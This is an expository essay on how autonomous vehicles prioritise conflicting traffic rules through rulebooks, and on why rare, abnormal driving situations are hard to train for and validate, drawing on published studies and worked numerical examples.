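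This is probably the best of the five results, but it depends on recognising when the exception applies. It is not obvious that a delivery truck counts as "stalled" when its driver has stopped on purpose. A truck waiting at the back of a queue for a red light is not stalled, and a taxi that treats it as stalled will drive up the oncoming lane beside a line of stationary cars.

Engineers can sometimes avoid a conflict between a rule and a goal by rewording the rule. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a car meets a broken-down vehicle, and one requirement is that it eventually return to its lane. The best of five trajectories passes the obstacle and returns, while two others make similar progress but stay out of the lane. Whether a traffic code lets a car cross a solid line if it later returns is a legal question.

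### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed a structure in which designers can set the priorities they are sure of and leave others open. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and used the method on its cars.

Censi and colleagues define a *rule* as a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations. The outcome includes the movements of all road users, so a rule can count harm to others. They advise designers to choose the function with violations in mind. For example, if a speed rule measures the time spent above the limit, a car that must briefly speed gets a lower score the sooner it slows down. A rule that scores 1 for any speeding gives no such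 incentive. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

A *rulebook* is a pair ⟨R, ≤⟩, where R is a finite set of rules and ≤ is a preorder on them. A preorder is a ranking in which every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and in which r₁ ≤ r₂ and r₂ ≤ r₃ together imply r₁ ≤ r₃. Two rules can rank equally or have no ranking relative to each other. As examples, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks collision avoidance strictly above the correct use of turn signals, and leaves the safety of property and the safety of animals unranked relative to each other.

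The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of outcomes:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked strictly above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, wherever x does worse on a rule, it does better on a more important one. Suppose the taxi's rulebook puts collision avoidance above both the line rule and the progress rule but doesn't rank those two against each other. Crossing the line does worse than waiting under the line rule, and the two tie on collision avoidance, the only higher rule, so crossing is not at least as good as waiting. Waiting does worse on progress, so by the same reasoning it is not at least as good as crossing. The two outcomes are therefore incomparable. The rulebook still excludes bad options. Pulling out at once and hitting the oncoming car is worse than either, and a detour with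 20 metres over the line and a 9-second delay is worse than the one with 12 metres and 8 seconds.

Censi and colleagues work through a similar case with four trajectories past an obstacle. They rank "don't get blocked" highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle are in between and are not ranked against each other.

| Trajectory | Blocked? | Leaves lane? | Too close to obstacle? | Path length |
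|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind it | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past in lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c: move out of the lane | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d: move out further | No | Yes | No | Longest |

This rulebook ranks b, c and d above a, and c above d because c is shorter. But b and c can't be ranked against each other until somebody decides whether lane keeping or clearance matters more. The full order is b, c, d, a if lane keeping matters more, and c, d, b, a if clearance does. When the team ran planners with the two versions, the car stayed in its lane under one and crossed the boundary under the other.

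### Refining a rulebook, and when refinement isn't enough

Designers can make a rulebook more specific by adding a priority between two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one (for example, as a weighted sum with positive weights), or adding a new rule below all the existing ones. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses an earlier strict preference between outcomes. A company could therefore add local rules to an international rulebook without rechecking every earlier preference.

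The new rule has to go at the bottom because it could overturn those preferences if it ranked higher. For example, if the taxi is waiting behind the truck in front of a fire station, ranking a new rule against blocking the exit above the line rule would reverse the decision to wait.

The older methods can also be understood through refinement. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats a weighted sum as the case where all rules have equal rank, and a lexicographic order as the case where every rule has its own rank. But equal rank doesn't determine the weights. Under the definition above, when rules have equal rank, one outcome beats another only if it is no worse on any of them, so designers still have to choose the weights when they merge the rules.

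Refining a rulebook preserves its earlier preferences, which is less useful in abnormal conditions, where those preferences may be wrong. In an example from *ScenicRules*, progress may rank above road-compliance rules for an ambulance on duty, even if that means driving against traffic. If an ordinary car's rulebook ranks compliance above progress, no refinement can reverse that order, so the vehicle needs a different rulebook and a way of telling when to use it. *ScenicRules* therefore offers its own orderings only as reference baselines. If a vehicle with several rulebooks misjudges the situation, it could apply the wrong ranking as well as get a fact wrong.

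In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. These would fall into about a dozen priority groups, and someone would have to justify how each group ranks against the others.

One of their experiments shows how much such a decision can matter. They gave the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. At 9.5 m/s and with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed almost 13 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and reduced the speed of impact. When collisions for which the car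 would be at fault ranked above those caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second ranking avoided legal blame but led to a harder impact, and the mathematics does not determine which ranking is better.

### Relaxing the least important rules first

A rulebook ranks trajectories but doesn't generate them. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) built a planner that first requires compliance with every rule and relaxes the least important ones only when necessary. In their version of a rulebook, which they call a "total order over equivalence classes", any two rules either have equal rank or one ranks above the other.

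Their planner enforces rules with control barrier functions. A control barrier function b is positive while the vehicle complies with a rule and zero at the boundary. The planner requires that

db/dt ≥ −k · b,

so b may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If it starts positive, it can't become negative. For the taxi approaching the truck, let b be the distance between them minus a 2-metre margin, and let k be 0.5 per second. With 20 metres to spare, the taxi may approach at up to 10 m/s. With 10 metres to spare it may do 5 m/s, and at the margin it must have stopped.

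That calculation assumes the planner can set the speed directly, but in Xiao and colleagues' model the controls are jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and steering acceleration, which affect position only indirectly. They therefore use a higher-order version that applies a similar condition to successive rates of change until one of the controls appears in it. At each moment, the resulting conditions are linear in the controls, and a computer can solve the small optimisation problem in under a hundredth of a second.

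The planner then works through the rules as follows:

1. It tries to find a trajectory that satisfies every rule as well as the physical limits of the vehicle.
2. If that is impossible, it relaxes the lowest class of rules. A relaxed rule becomes a penalty that grows with the violation.
3. If that fails too, it tries further combinations of classes, in order of the most important class that each contains.
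4. It stops at the first combination that works, and reports which rules the trajectory broke.

With three classes, a planner has to try at most eight combinations. With the dozen groups that Censi and colleagues envisaged, it might have to try 4,096, each requiring its own sequence of optimisations. Most conflicts would presumably be resolved after far fewer, but a planner can't rely on that.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method in three simulated scenes with parked cars, moving cars and pedestrians. In one scene, a parked car blocked the way, much like the truck, and a pedestrian had just climbed out of it. No trajectory satisfied every rule, so the planner relaxed the lowest-ranked rule, the minimum speed, and the vehicle stopped behind the parked car. This was the best possible trajectory by the paper's definition, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might be undesirable. They also relaxed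 the lane-keeping and comfort rules by hand, and the vehicle drove round the car. Their intervention is good evidence that their ranking didn't fully express what they wanted.

They also use the method to grade trajectories. A trajectory fails if the planner can find a better one. In their first scene, a hand-drawn trajectory scored 0.682 for violating the minimum speed and the planner's scored 0.539, so the hand-drawn one failed. They acknowledge that this standard could fail far too many trajectories, since even a slightly better alternative is enough, and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

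### Turning the order into a single reward

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted to avoid searching through combinations. They number the rules from 1, the most important, to N, and combine them into one reward that always favours the higher-ranked trajectory:

R = Σ [ a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N ], summed over i = 1 to N.

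Here ρᵢ is the robustness of rule i, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the rule. The step function is 0 for negative values and 1 otherwise, so each satisfied rule adds a fixed bonus. The constant a must be greater than 2, and every ρᵢ must lie between −a/2 and a/2.

The formula works because each rule's bonus exceeds everything that the less important rules could contribute. With three rules and a = 2.01, the bonuses are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The lower two add up to 6.05, which is 2.07 less than the top one. The remaining term, the average robustness, can differ by at most 2.01 between two trajectories, which is too little to change the ranking. In the truck example, suppose the rules, from most to least important, are no collision, no crossing of the solid line, and a minimum speed. Waiting satisfies the first two and gets bonuses of 8.12 + 4.04 = 12.16. Crossing satisfies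 the first and third and gets 8.12 + 2.01 = 10.13, so the taxi waits.

This is a kind of weighted sum, but it avoids the earlier problem because robustness has upper and lower limits. Veer and colleagues compress the raw values into that range, so an hour's delay can't count for much more than a few minutes' delay, and no delay can outweigh the line rule.

The planner first builds a tree of rough candidate trajectories. At each of five points, it can choose either of two accelerations (5 m/s² forwards or backwards) and any of three steering angles, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776 branches. It scores them all in parallel on a graphics processor in less than 0.04 seconds and keeps the best. An optimiser then improves that candidate in ten small steps, using a smoothed version of the reward because the step function has no useful slope. The vehicle carries out only the first action before the planner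 starts again. On a powerful desktop computer, a full cycle took 0.09 to 0.11 seconds on average and 0.13 at most, or roughly 7 to 10 plans per second. The rough search makes the optimiser less likely to get stuck on a poor trajectory, but it doesn't guarantee the best one available.

The same settings worked in all six test scenes. In one, the car was going too fast to stop behind a stationary vehicle, so it crossed a solid line and passed on the shoulder. In another, the car was going slowly enough to stop and did so. Both results follow correctly from the order of the rules, but it is odd that a car that arrives too fast gets past the obstacle while one that arrives at a moderate speed may be stuck behind it.

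Another weakness is that the step function records only whether a trajectory satisfies a rule. Suppose a car can't avoid a collision, but can either stay in its lane and hit something at 50 km/h or cross the line and hit it at 10 km/h. Both trajectories break the collision rule, but the one at 50 km/h ranks higher because it obeys the line rule. A strict order that uses the degree of violation, as a totally ordered rulebook does, would choose the slower impact. The method of Veer and colleagues is therefore much less attractive when the vehicle can't satisfy the important rules.

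### Weights that imitate a strict order

Later work has tried to keep the speed of weighted sums while still respecting priorities. Halder and colleagues point out that, in general, no set of weights can reproduce a strict order exactly. They get around this problem by rounding each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combining the results into a single binary number, with the more important rules in the leading digits.

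In decimal form, a four-digit score could use its first two digits for the line rule, in metres, and its last two for progress, in seconds. Waiting would score 0030 and crossing 1208, so waiting is preferred because its score is lower. This is the same as a penalty of 100 points per metre plus one per second, except that delays can't exceed 99 seconds. That cap lets the score imitate a strict order, just as the limits on robustness do for Veer and colleagues. However, the score is less precise, since a wheel that strays 40 centimetres over the line would round to zero.

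In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that only approximates a strict order of priority. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Their planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and sets the tiers' penalties orders of magnitude apart. They acknowledge that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. This applies even to collision avoidance, which carries the largest penalty but isn't a hard limit.

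Two other details of the design weaken the ranking. The penalties are quadratic, so a violation one-tenth as large receives only one-hundredth of the penalty, and very small violations are barely penalized. Also, at each moment, the worst violation in a tier sets a single penalty for all the rules in that tier. A car that is already breaking the speed limit could therefore break the traffic-light rule to a lesser degree without increasing the tier's penalty.

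Hajieghrary and colleagues ran the planner ten times a second in simulation on 150 scenes recorded by Waymo vehicles. Its average compliance with sixteen safety and regulatory rules differed by only 0.04 percentage points from that of a replay of the recorded human driving. But its compliance was 2.9 points lower for staying off non-traversable surfaces and 2.3 points lower for the speed limit, mainly in the hardest scenes. They call the planner a prototype and don't claim that it is formally safe. The planner logs how far it relaxed each rule in each cycle, which is a practical advantage because engineers can inspect the log after an incident.

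The planner predicts only three seconds ahead, so it can't account for the whole 30-second wait behind the truck, or even the full 8-second detour. If each cycle compares three more seconds of waiting with the penalty for crossing the line, the taxi may wait every time. The weights produce the sensible comparison of 26 against 30 only if another component estimates how long the truck will stay or adds up the time the taxi has already lost.

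### Correct facts and chosen scenes

Most of this evidence comes from simulations that give the planner information it would not have on a road. Veer and colleagues assume that the planner has the map and the other vehicles' future movements, and leave estimation errors to later work. In the scenes used by Xiao and colleagues, parked cars are already labelled as parked. The tests therefore show that a planner can apply a given ranking quickly, and sometimes that the ranking has unwelcome results. They can't show how often the planner would choose correctly if it had to work out whether a stopped truck was parked or queueing.

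Uncertainty also creates a problem for the strict order. On a real road, every trajectory carries some probability of a collision. If the planner ranks trajectories by that probability first, it will choose one that lowers the probability by one in a billion, however much delay that adds. Designers can treat risks below some threshold as equal, but setting the threshold means trading safety against progress, which the strict order was supposed to avoid. Researchers are working on the problem, and the two papers from 2026 on risk-aware rulebooks extend the framework to uncertain outcomes.

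The small number of scenes also limits this evidence. Veer and colleagues designed and tested six, and Xiao and colleagues three. The 150 recorded scenes represent traffic better, but they don't show how often real vehicles meet conflicts for which nobody has set a priority.

### When a vehicle may break the law

All these methods let a vehicle break a traffic rule under some conditions. People disagree about which conditions justify it.

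Necessity is the least controversial ground for breaking a traffic rule. Manas and colleagues describe it as a legal defence that human drivers can invoke when they break a rule to prevent a greater harm, and report that some researchers have tried to encode it. Censi and colleagues apply the same idea in their rulebook, which lets a car cross a double solid line to avoid a crash. But necessity does little to justify breaking a rule in the case of the taxi behind the truck, where the only harm is a late passenger.

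Aptiv defends a broader standard of **common practice**. Its *Structured AI and Rulebooks* uses nearly the same example, a double-parked truck that forces a detour across solid lane markings, and says an automated vehicle should behave "just as a safe human driver would". This avoids the absurd result of a vehicle waiting behind the truck all night. Aptiv also has a commercial interest in this standard, since it wants to sell vehicles that don't get stuck. The standard doesn't settle which human habits count as safe, and most of the motorway drivers in the German recordings broke at least one rule.

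Maierhofer and colleagues come closest to defending **strict compliance**, but their argument that automated vehicles react faster doesn't help when a truck blocks the lane, since the vehicle is still blocked however fast it reacts. A better argument for strictness here is that a fleet applies the same policy everywhere. A company that ranks progress above obeying a lane line has decided in advance to break the law thousands of times, rather than making one judgement about one street as a driver does.

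Manas and colleagues regard the tension between lawful and natural driving as unresolved. They note that a vehicle that never edges forward at a four-way stop might wait forever, but edging forward too early can itself be a violation. They suggest that the industry may push for a flexible legal standard of the "reasonable" automated vehicle. When a system does break a rule, they want it to keep the violation minimal and leave a record that others can audit.

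For delays, a written exception seems better than either a general licence to copy human drivers or an absolute ban. It makes the detour lawful under public conditions that are the same for every company. Legislators would have to write it. Censi and colleagues propose something similar for priorities that concern safety and liability, arguing that national or global regulation should set these after public debate, rather than engineers. Aptiv also wants common principles, and offers its own rulebook structure as a guide for the officials who would write them. Regulators who used it would start from a ranking drafted by a company they regulate.

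## Why unusual situations are harder than ordinary ones

In most rulebook experiments, the planner receives correct facts and faces a conflict that researchers chose in advance. A vehicle in an abnormal situation may have incorrect facts and face an unanticipated conflict. Because such situations are rare, there is little training data for them, and it is hard to measure how often a system fails in them. They also often depend on several facts at once and can involve exceptions that nobody wrote down.

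### How rarity weakens training

A learned planner improves through many small corrections. The training software runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's parameters (its internal numbers), and applies the average change. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this works badly when only a tiny share of the examples contains information about danger. They call this problem the curse of rarity.

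Suppose one example in 1,000 shows a dangerous situation and pushes some parameter up by about 1 unit. The other 999 push it up or down at random, also by about 1 unit, and cancel out in the long run. The useful part of the average push is then 0.001. The random part is about 1/√n for a batch of n examples, so the batch needs about a million examples before the useful part is as large as the random part. If engineers could pick out the dangerous examples and ignore the rest, a batch of one or two thousand would be enough.

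Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If a share ρ of the data is informative, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate that uses only the informative data. An event that is ten times rarer therefore raises this minimum tenfold, which is still a severe increase. They call the growth exponential because they define rarity as a logarithm. They report that the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle less than a thousand to one.

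Informative data is difficult to pick out. In an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng explain that training needs near misses as well as crashes. The problem gets worse as systems improve, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from.

The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that all examples are equally noisy. Liu and Feng expect the noise assumption to hold roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. The assumption that ordinary driving contributes nothing seems too strong for some abnormal conditions. Practice braking for parked vans probably helps a planner brake for a fallen tree, though it won't help it much in responding to a police officer's gesture.

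### Unfamiliar situations and confident errors

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets on the road. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) warn that statistical safety guarantees no longer hold once it occurs. They propose measuring a quantity such as traffic density during the drive and generating synthetic data to match it. This suits changes that an instrument can measure, but many rule changes can't be measured that way.

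A network may also give no sign that its input is unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied classifiers built from a very common component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. If an input moves outward in a straight line, it eventually stays in one region, where the score of each class changes at a constant rate. With two classes, the usual formula for confidence is

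confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the lead of the winning class. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, 5 gives 99.3 per cent and 10 gives 99.995 per cent. The lead almost always keeps growing with distance, so the confidence approaches 100 per cent where there are no training examples at all.

This flaw can be avoided. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a classifier whose confidence spreads almost evenly over the classes far from the training data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar guarantee by adding an extra class. The theorem also concerns inputs extremely far from the training data, and a photograph of a strange vehicle isn't that far away because pixel values have an upper limit. Confidence is still a poor way to detect unfamiliar input, but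 the theorem gives no estimate of how often a driving system is confidently wrong.

Simulated driving gives a better idea of how much worse planners perform in unfamiliar conditions. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners developed on recorded driving from North America and Singapore in 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco. The new scenes contained far more pedestrians and cyclists. Three of the planners learned by copying human drivers (imitation learning) and one learned from rewards (reinforcement learning). The planners' scores, out of 100, combine safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort.

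| Planner | Method | Familiar places | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, replayed | Recording | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation learning | 89.9 | 37.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation learning plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation learning | 84.3 | 34.0 |

PDM-Closed, the planner with hand-written rules, lost nearly half its score even though it doesn't learn from recordings. The whole fall therefore can't be due to trained networks meeting unfamiliar scenes. The new scenes were probably harder in themselves, and the rules may have suited the old places better. PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions in 89 per cent of the new scenes, the same share as CaRL, but it made only half as much progress as the human driver.

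*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method aimed at repairing such losses during the drive by adjusting about 0.11 per cent of a model's parameters in 20 milliseconds. Under severe shift, it reversed on average 36 per cent of the loss in trajectory accuracy and 30 per cent of the increase in collision rate, but only 9 per cent of the loss in the overall driving score.

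### When several facts must be right at once

At roadworks, a taxi may need to establish five facts: the cones close its lane, the worker's sign reads "slow" and not "stop", the sign is meant for the taxi's side of the works, the temporary arrow points into the oncoming lane, and nothing is approaching in that lane. If the system gets each fact right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵). At 90 per cent each, it gets all five right about 59 per cent of the time.

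The 59 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because low sun or spray on a camera can cause several at once. Such overlap makes the figure too pessimistic. With each of the five facts right 90 per cent of the time, the system would have every fact right in 90 per cent of scenes if the errors always occurred together, and in only 50 per cent if they never overlapped. If each fact were right 99 per cent of the time, the range would be 95 to 99 per cent, so independence would hardly matter.

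Liu and Feng observe that misclassifying an object in a series of camera frames can be dangerous, even though misclassifying it in a single frame may not matter. If the system misread one frame in 100 and these errors were independent, the probability of misreading ten frames in a row would be 1 in 10²⁰. But if an odd pose makes the worker look like a signpost in one frame, the pose will usually still be there in the next. Long runs of errors are therefore much more likely than they would be if the errors were independent.

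Canevaro and colleagues tested a similar effect on control by adding random errors to steering and acceleration. The errors either changed at every time step or persisted for about half a second. At the strongest setting, Diffusion Planner's score in familiar places fell from 89.9 to 63.4 with changing errors and to 52.9 with persistent ones, even though the experiment's settings imply that the persistent errors were typically about half as large. CaRL lost only a few points in either case.

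### Right facts and the wrong action

A system can also identify every object correctly and still do the wrong thing, because no list of rules and exceptions is complete. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a ball rolls into the street, and a sensible driver slows down because a child may follow. If the planner's rules treat the ball only as a small, harmless object, detecting it accurately won't make the planner brake.

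*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) separates some failures of this kind from failures of perception. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar event and the other an altered version, such as a construction site without its usual warning sign. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones.

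The model PlanT 2.0 received the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it could not make perception errors. Its success rate still fell from 85 to 58 per cent. On roads that trucks, vans or hay bales blocked completely, the average of its success rate and driving score fell by 69.5 per cent. At construction sites, this average fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that the model had linked cones with changing lanes and had not learned a general concept of a blocked path.

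In the four strongest models, the combined score fell by 7.2 per cent when the vehicle had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, but by 53.6 per cent when the situation required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or following pedestrians who were walking in the lane. Factual errors were sometimes harmless. For example, two models misjudged which way a parked car was facing but still drove round it.

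Stopping at a blocked road is hardly an unwritten exception, so most of these results show a missing behaviour rather than a wrongly chosen rule. Another test comes closer to showing the latter. Two models collided noticeably more often when the vehicle that took their right of way was an ordinary car instead of an emergency vehicle. They had apparently learned the false, unwritten rule that only emergency vehicles do this.

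A planner with hand-written rules and exact object positions lost less than 2 per cent on the altered routes. This suggests that adding rules for a missing case solves it, at least when the planner's information is correct. But the researchers had extended that planner to cover their new scenarios, so its result is weak evidence of how it would handle cases they hadn't thought of.

### How many miles a test needs

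Suppose a vehicle fails with probability p per mile. The chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). To show with confidence C that the true failure rate is below p, a test must be long enough for a vehicle with that rate to pass by luck with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C gives

n = −ln(1 − C)/p.

At 95 per cent confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this method to the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, 100 cars would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

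Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound, because real vehicles will have failures. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, which a fleet as safe as human drivers would reach after about 8.8 billion miles.

The same formula works for encounters with a particular situation. Suppose a vehicle meets one such situation every 100,000 miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1 per cent of these encounters, the company would need about 300 of them without a failure, which would take 30 million miles. If the vehicle failed once, the company would need about 474 encounters in total, or 47 million miles.

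Large fleets have weakened this argument. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. They would have met the hypothetical situation, which occurs once every 100,000 miles, about 13 times, and 13 successes would have ruled out only failure rates above roughly 21 per cent. Waymo now counts more than 200 million miles without a driver, enough for about 2,000 encounters. However, a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles would have come up only about 20 times.

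The calculation also assumes that all encounters are interchangeable and that the system doesn't change. A hundred encounters with police officers in daylight reveal little about how the vehicle will respond to an officer at night in the rain, and a major software update may make the older encounters less relevant. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many self-driving vehicles are on the road. In that case, the public would be exposed to the risk before anyone could measure it accurately.

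### People also find unusual situations hard

Kalra and Paddock say that bad weather and complex surroundings challenge both human drivers and automated driving systems. It is therefore fair to argue that automated systems need only do better than people, but that standard doesn't make unusual situations any easier for the machine. Testing whether a system meets it requires human crash rates for the same situations, since the average for all driving mostly reflects ordinary miles.

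Canevaro and colleagues' data show that people managed the particular scenes tested, but not how often people fail in such places. The replayed human drivers lost under 6 points in the new scenes while the planners lost between 21 and 56, which seems to count against this reply. However, the researchers had discarded scenes in which the replayed driver caused a collision, left the road or made too little progress. They had also relaxed several scoring thresholds, because the human score would have been about 65 under the original ones and they considered most of the penalties spurious.

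Liu and Feng mention that people learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, which is a better reason to think that people cope well with rare events. Nobody can meet every kind of obstruction in that time, so a new driver must rely heavily on general knowledge.

### Whether reasoning can replace experience

A larger model trained on vast amounts of text and images might work out what a hand-painted "road closed" sign means even if its driving data contained none. Liu and Feng's possible remedies include better generalisation and reasoning, more data on rare events, and driving that avoids dangerous situations.

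Tests by the chip company NVIDIA provide evidence for the reply. Its model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short explanation linking what it detects to a driving decision, then produces a trajectory. NVIDIA compared it with a version trained only on trajectories, measuring how far the closest of six proposed trajectories was from the recorded one. Over six seconds, explanations reduced the average distance from 0.834 to 0.794 metres on a general test set and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres on challenging cases. The improvement was more than twice as large on the challenging cases, as expected if the reply is right. In simulation, the model that writes explanations also left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters.

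These results come from NVIDIA, the model's developer, and similarity to a recorded path is an imperfect measure of whether the model applied the right rule. NVIDIA also acknowledges that a model trained only by imitation can give explanations that cite causes not present in the scene or contradict the trajectory. It added reinforcement learning to reduce both problems.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, question whether written reasoning affects the plan. They trained driving models on about 50,000 recorded situations and removed one kind of information at a time. Removing the reasoning barely changed the planning scores, whereas removing information about the vehicle's motion and route caused large drops. A model with no images and no reasoning did at least as well as the full model. Reinforcement learning did little to restore the link between reasoning and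 plan. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning may be a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

The two results are compatible because NVIDIA tested whether training with explanations improves trajectories, while Song and colleagues tested whether the plan depends on the explanations. Most of the situations Song and colleagues used were also simple or moderately difficult. When a car is cruising along a clear road, its current speed and route almost determine the next few seconds, so reasoning can add little. The objection would be much stronger if the same experiment, run only in abnormal conditions, gave the same result.

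*Fail2Drive* tested unfamiliar situations, where a language component did not guarantee success. SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model, saw its success rate fall from 79 to 55 per cent, a larger relative drop than any other model that worked from sensor data. When pedestrians were walking in its lane, it often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it collided in 87 per cent of cases. The success rate of a more recent planner, *AlignDrive* (2026), fell from 80 to 62 per cent on the same benchmark, close to the average relative drop of the seven earlier models.

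Speed is another obstacle. Deliberation is slow, but a vehicle must be controlled within milliseconds, and Yu and colleagues regard this conflict as unresolved. NVIDIA reports that its model responds in 99 milliseconds on a vehicle. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time, so short explanations seem feasible. Longer deliberation would need a separate, slower component like Waymo's. On present evidence, reasoning probably helps in hard cases, but unfamiliar cases remain harder than familiar ones.

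### Whether simulation can replace it

Engineers can simulate a thousand blocked roads in an afternoon, and they have methods for concentrating simulated driving on rare events. The results for CaRL support this approach. CaRL learned by driving in simulation, where it had to recover from its own mistakes, and it did much better in the new scenes than the planners that copied recordings. But Canevaro and colleagues point out that its training rewards also matched what their benchmark measures, so they can't tell how much of the advantage came from practice. In *DriveMLP* (2026), a planner trained in simulation also coped better with disturbed controls than one that copied recordings. According to the paper, though, such disturbances aren't the same as a change in the meaning of a scene.

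A simulator contains only the situations and behaviour that its builders or their recordings supply. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulated behaviour can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, and so misdirect development. Canevaro and colleagues point out that a simulator replaying one car's sensor recordings omits anyone who was hidden from that car. A planner that takes a different path from the recorded car's can then drive through a space that looks empty but had a pedestrian in it.

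Simulation can supply many copies of a known rare case, which helps with both training and validation. It is much less useful for cases nobody has imagined. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that testing can never fully resolve the problem of rare situations, and they limit their claims to simulation.

### What the arguments can establish without measurement

These arguments show that a good record in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how a system will perform in abnormal conditions. The mileage formula also shows how much evidence a company would need to support a particular claim. Without measurements, though, these arguments can't establish how often a given system fails in an abnormal condition, or how much those failures add to the total.

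Suppose a system fails once per million ordinary miles and in 1 per cent of its encounters with the invented situation above. It is then 10,000 times as likely to fail in an encounter as in an ordinary mile. But encounters occur only once every 100,000 miles, so they add one failure per 10 million miles, or about 9 per cent of the total. If the system failed in half of its encounters, they would account for more than 80 per cent of failures, and the arguments in this section are consistent with either share.

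## Experiments on teaching learned planners to follow rules

Written rules could fill gaps in the training data for abnormal conditions. If no recording shows a car slowing down for ice, engineers can still write a rule requiring it, then either train the network to obey the rule or check the network's output against it. Researchers have tried both methods in simulation, sometimes with large gains.

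### How a rule reaches a planner that learns

Most learned planners start with imitation learning, which trains a network to minimise the average difference between its output and what a recorded driver did. The network is given no explicit rules and learns to stop at red lights because the recorded drivers stopped.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that this measure misses much of what makes driving good. Two trajectories can be equally close to the recorded one even though one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason. The measure can also miss rule violations. Suppose the recorded driver stopped half a metre before a stop line. A trajectory that ends 1.5 metres before the line and one that ends half a metre beyond it are both a metre off, so they score equally well on imitation, even though the second is illegal.

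Engineers can choose better demonstrations for a planner to copy. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) describes a planner fine-tuned on about 29,000 trajectories from an "oracle", an expert that follows the traffic signs. The researchers also gave the planner a memory for the sign in force and its posted value, because a speed limit still applies after the sign is out of view. Without this memory, the planner would have difficulty copying lawful driving, because its input would not include the reason for the expert's speed.

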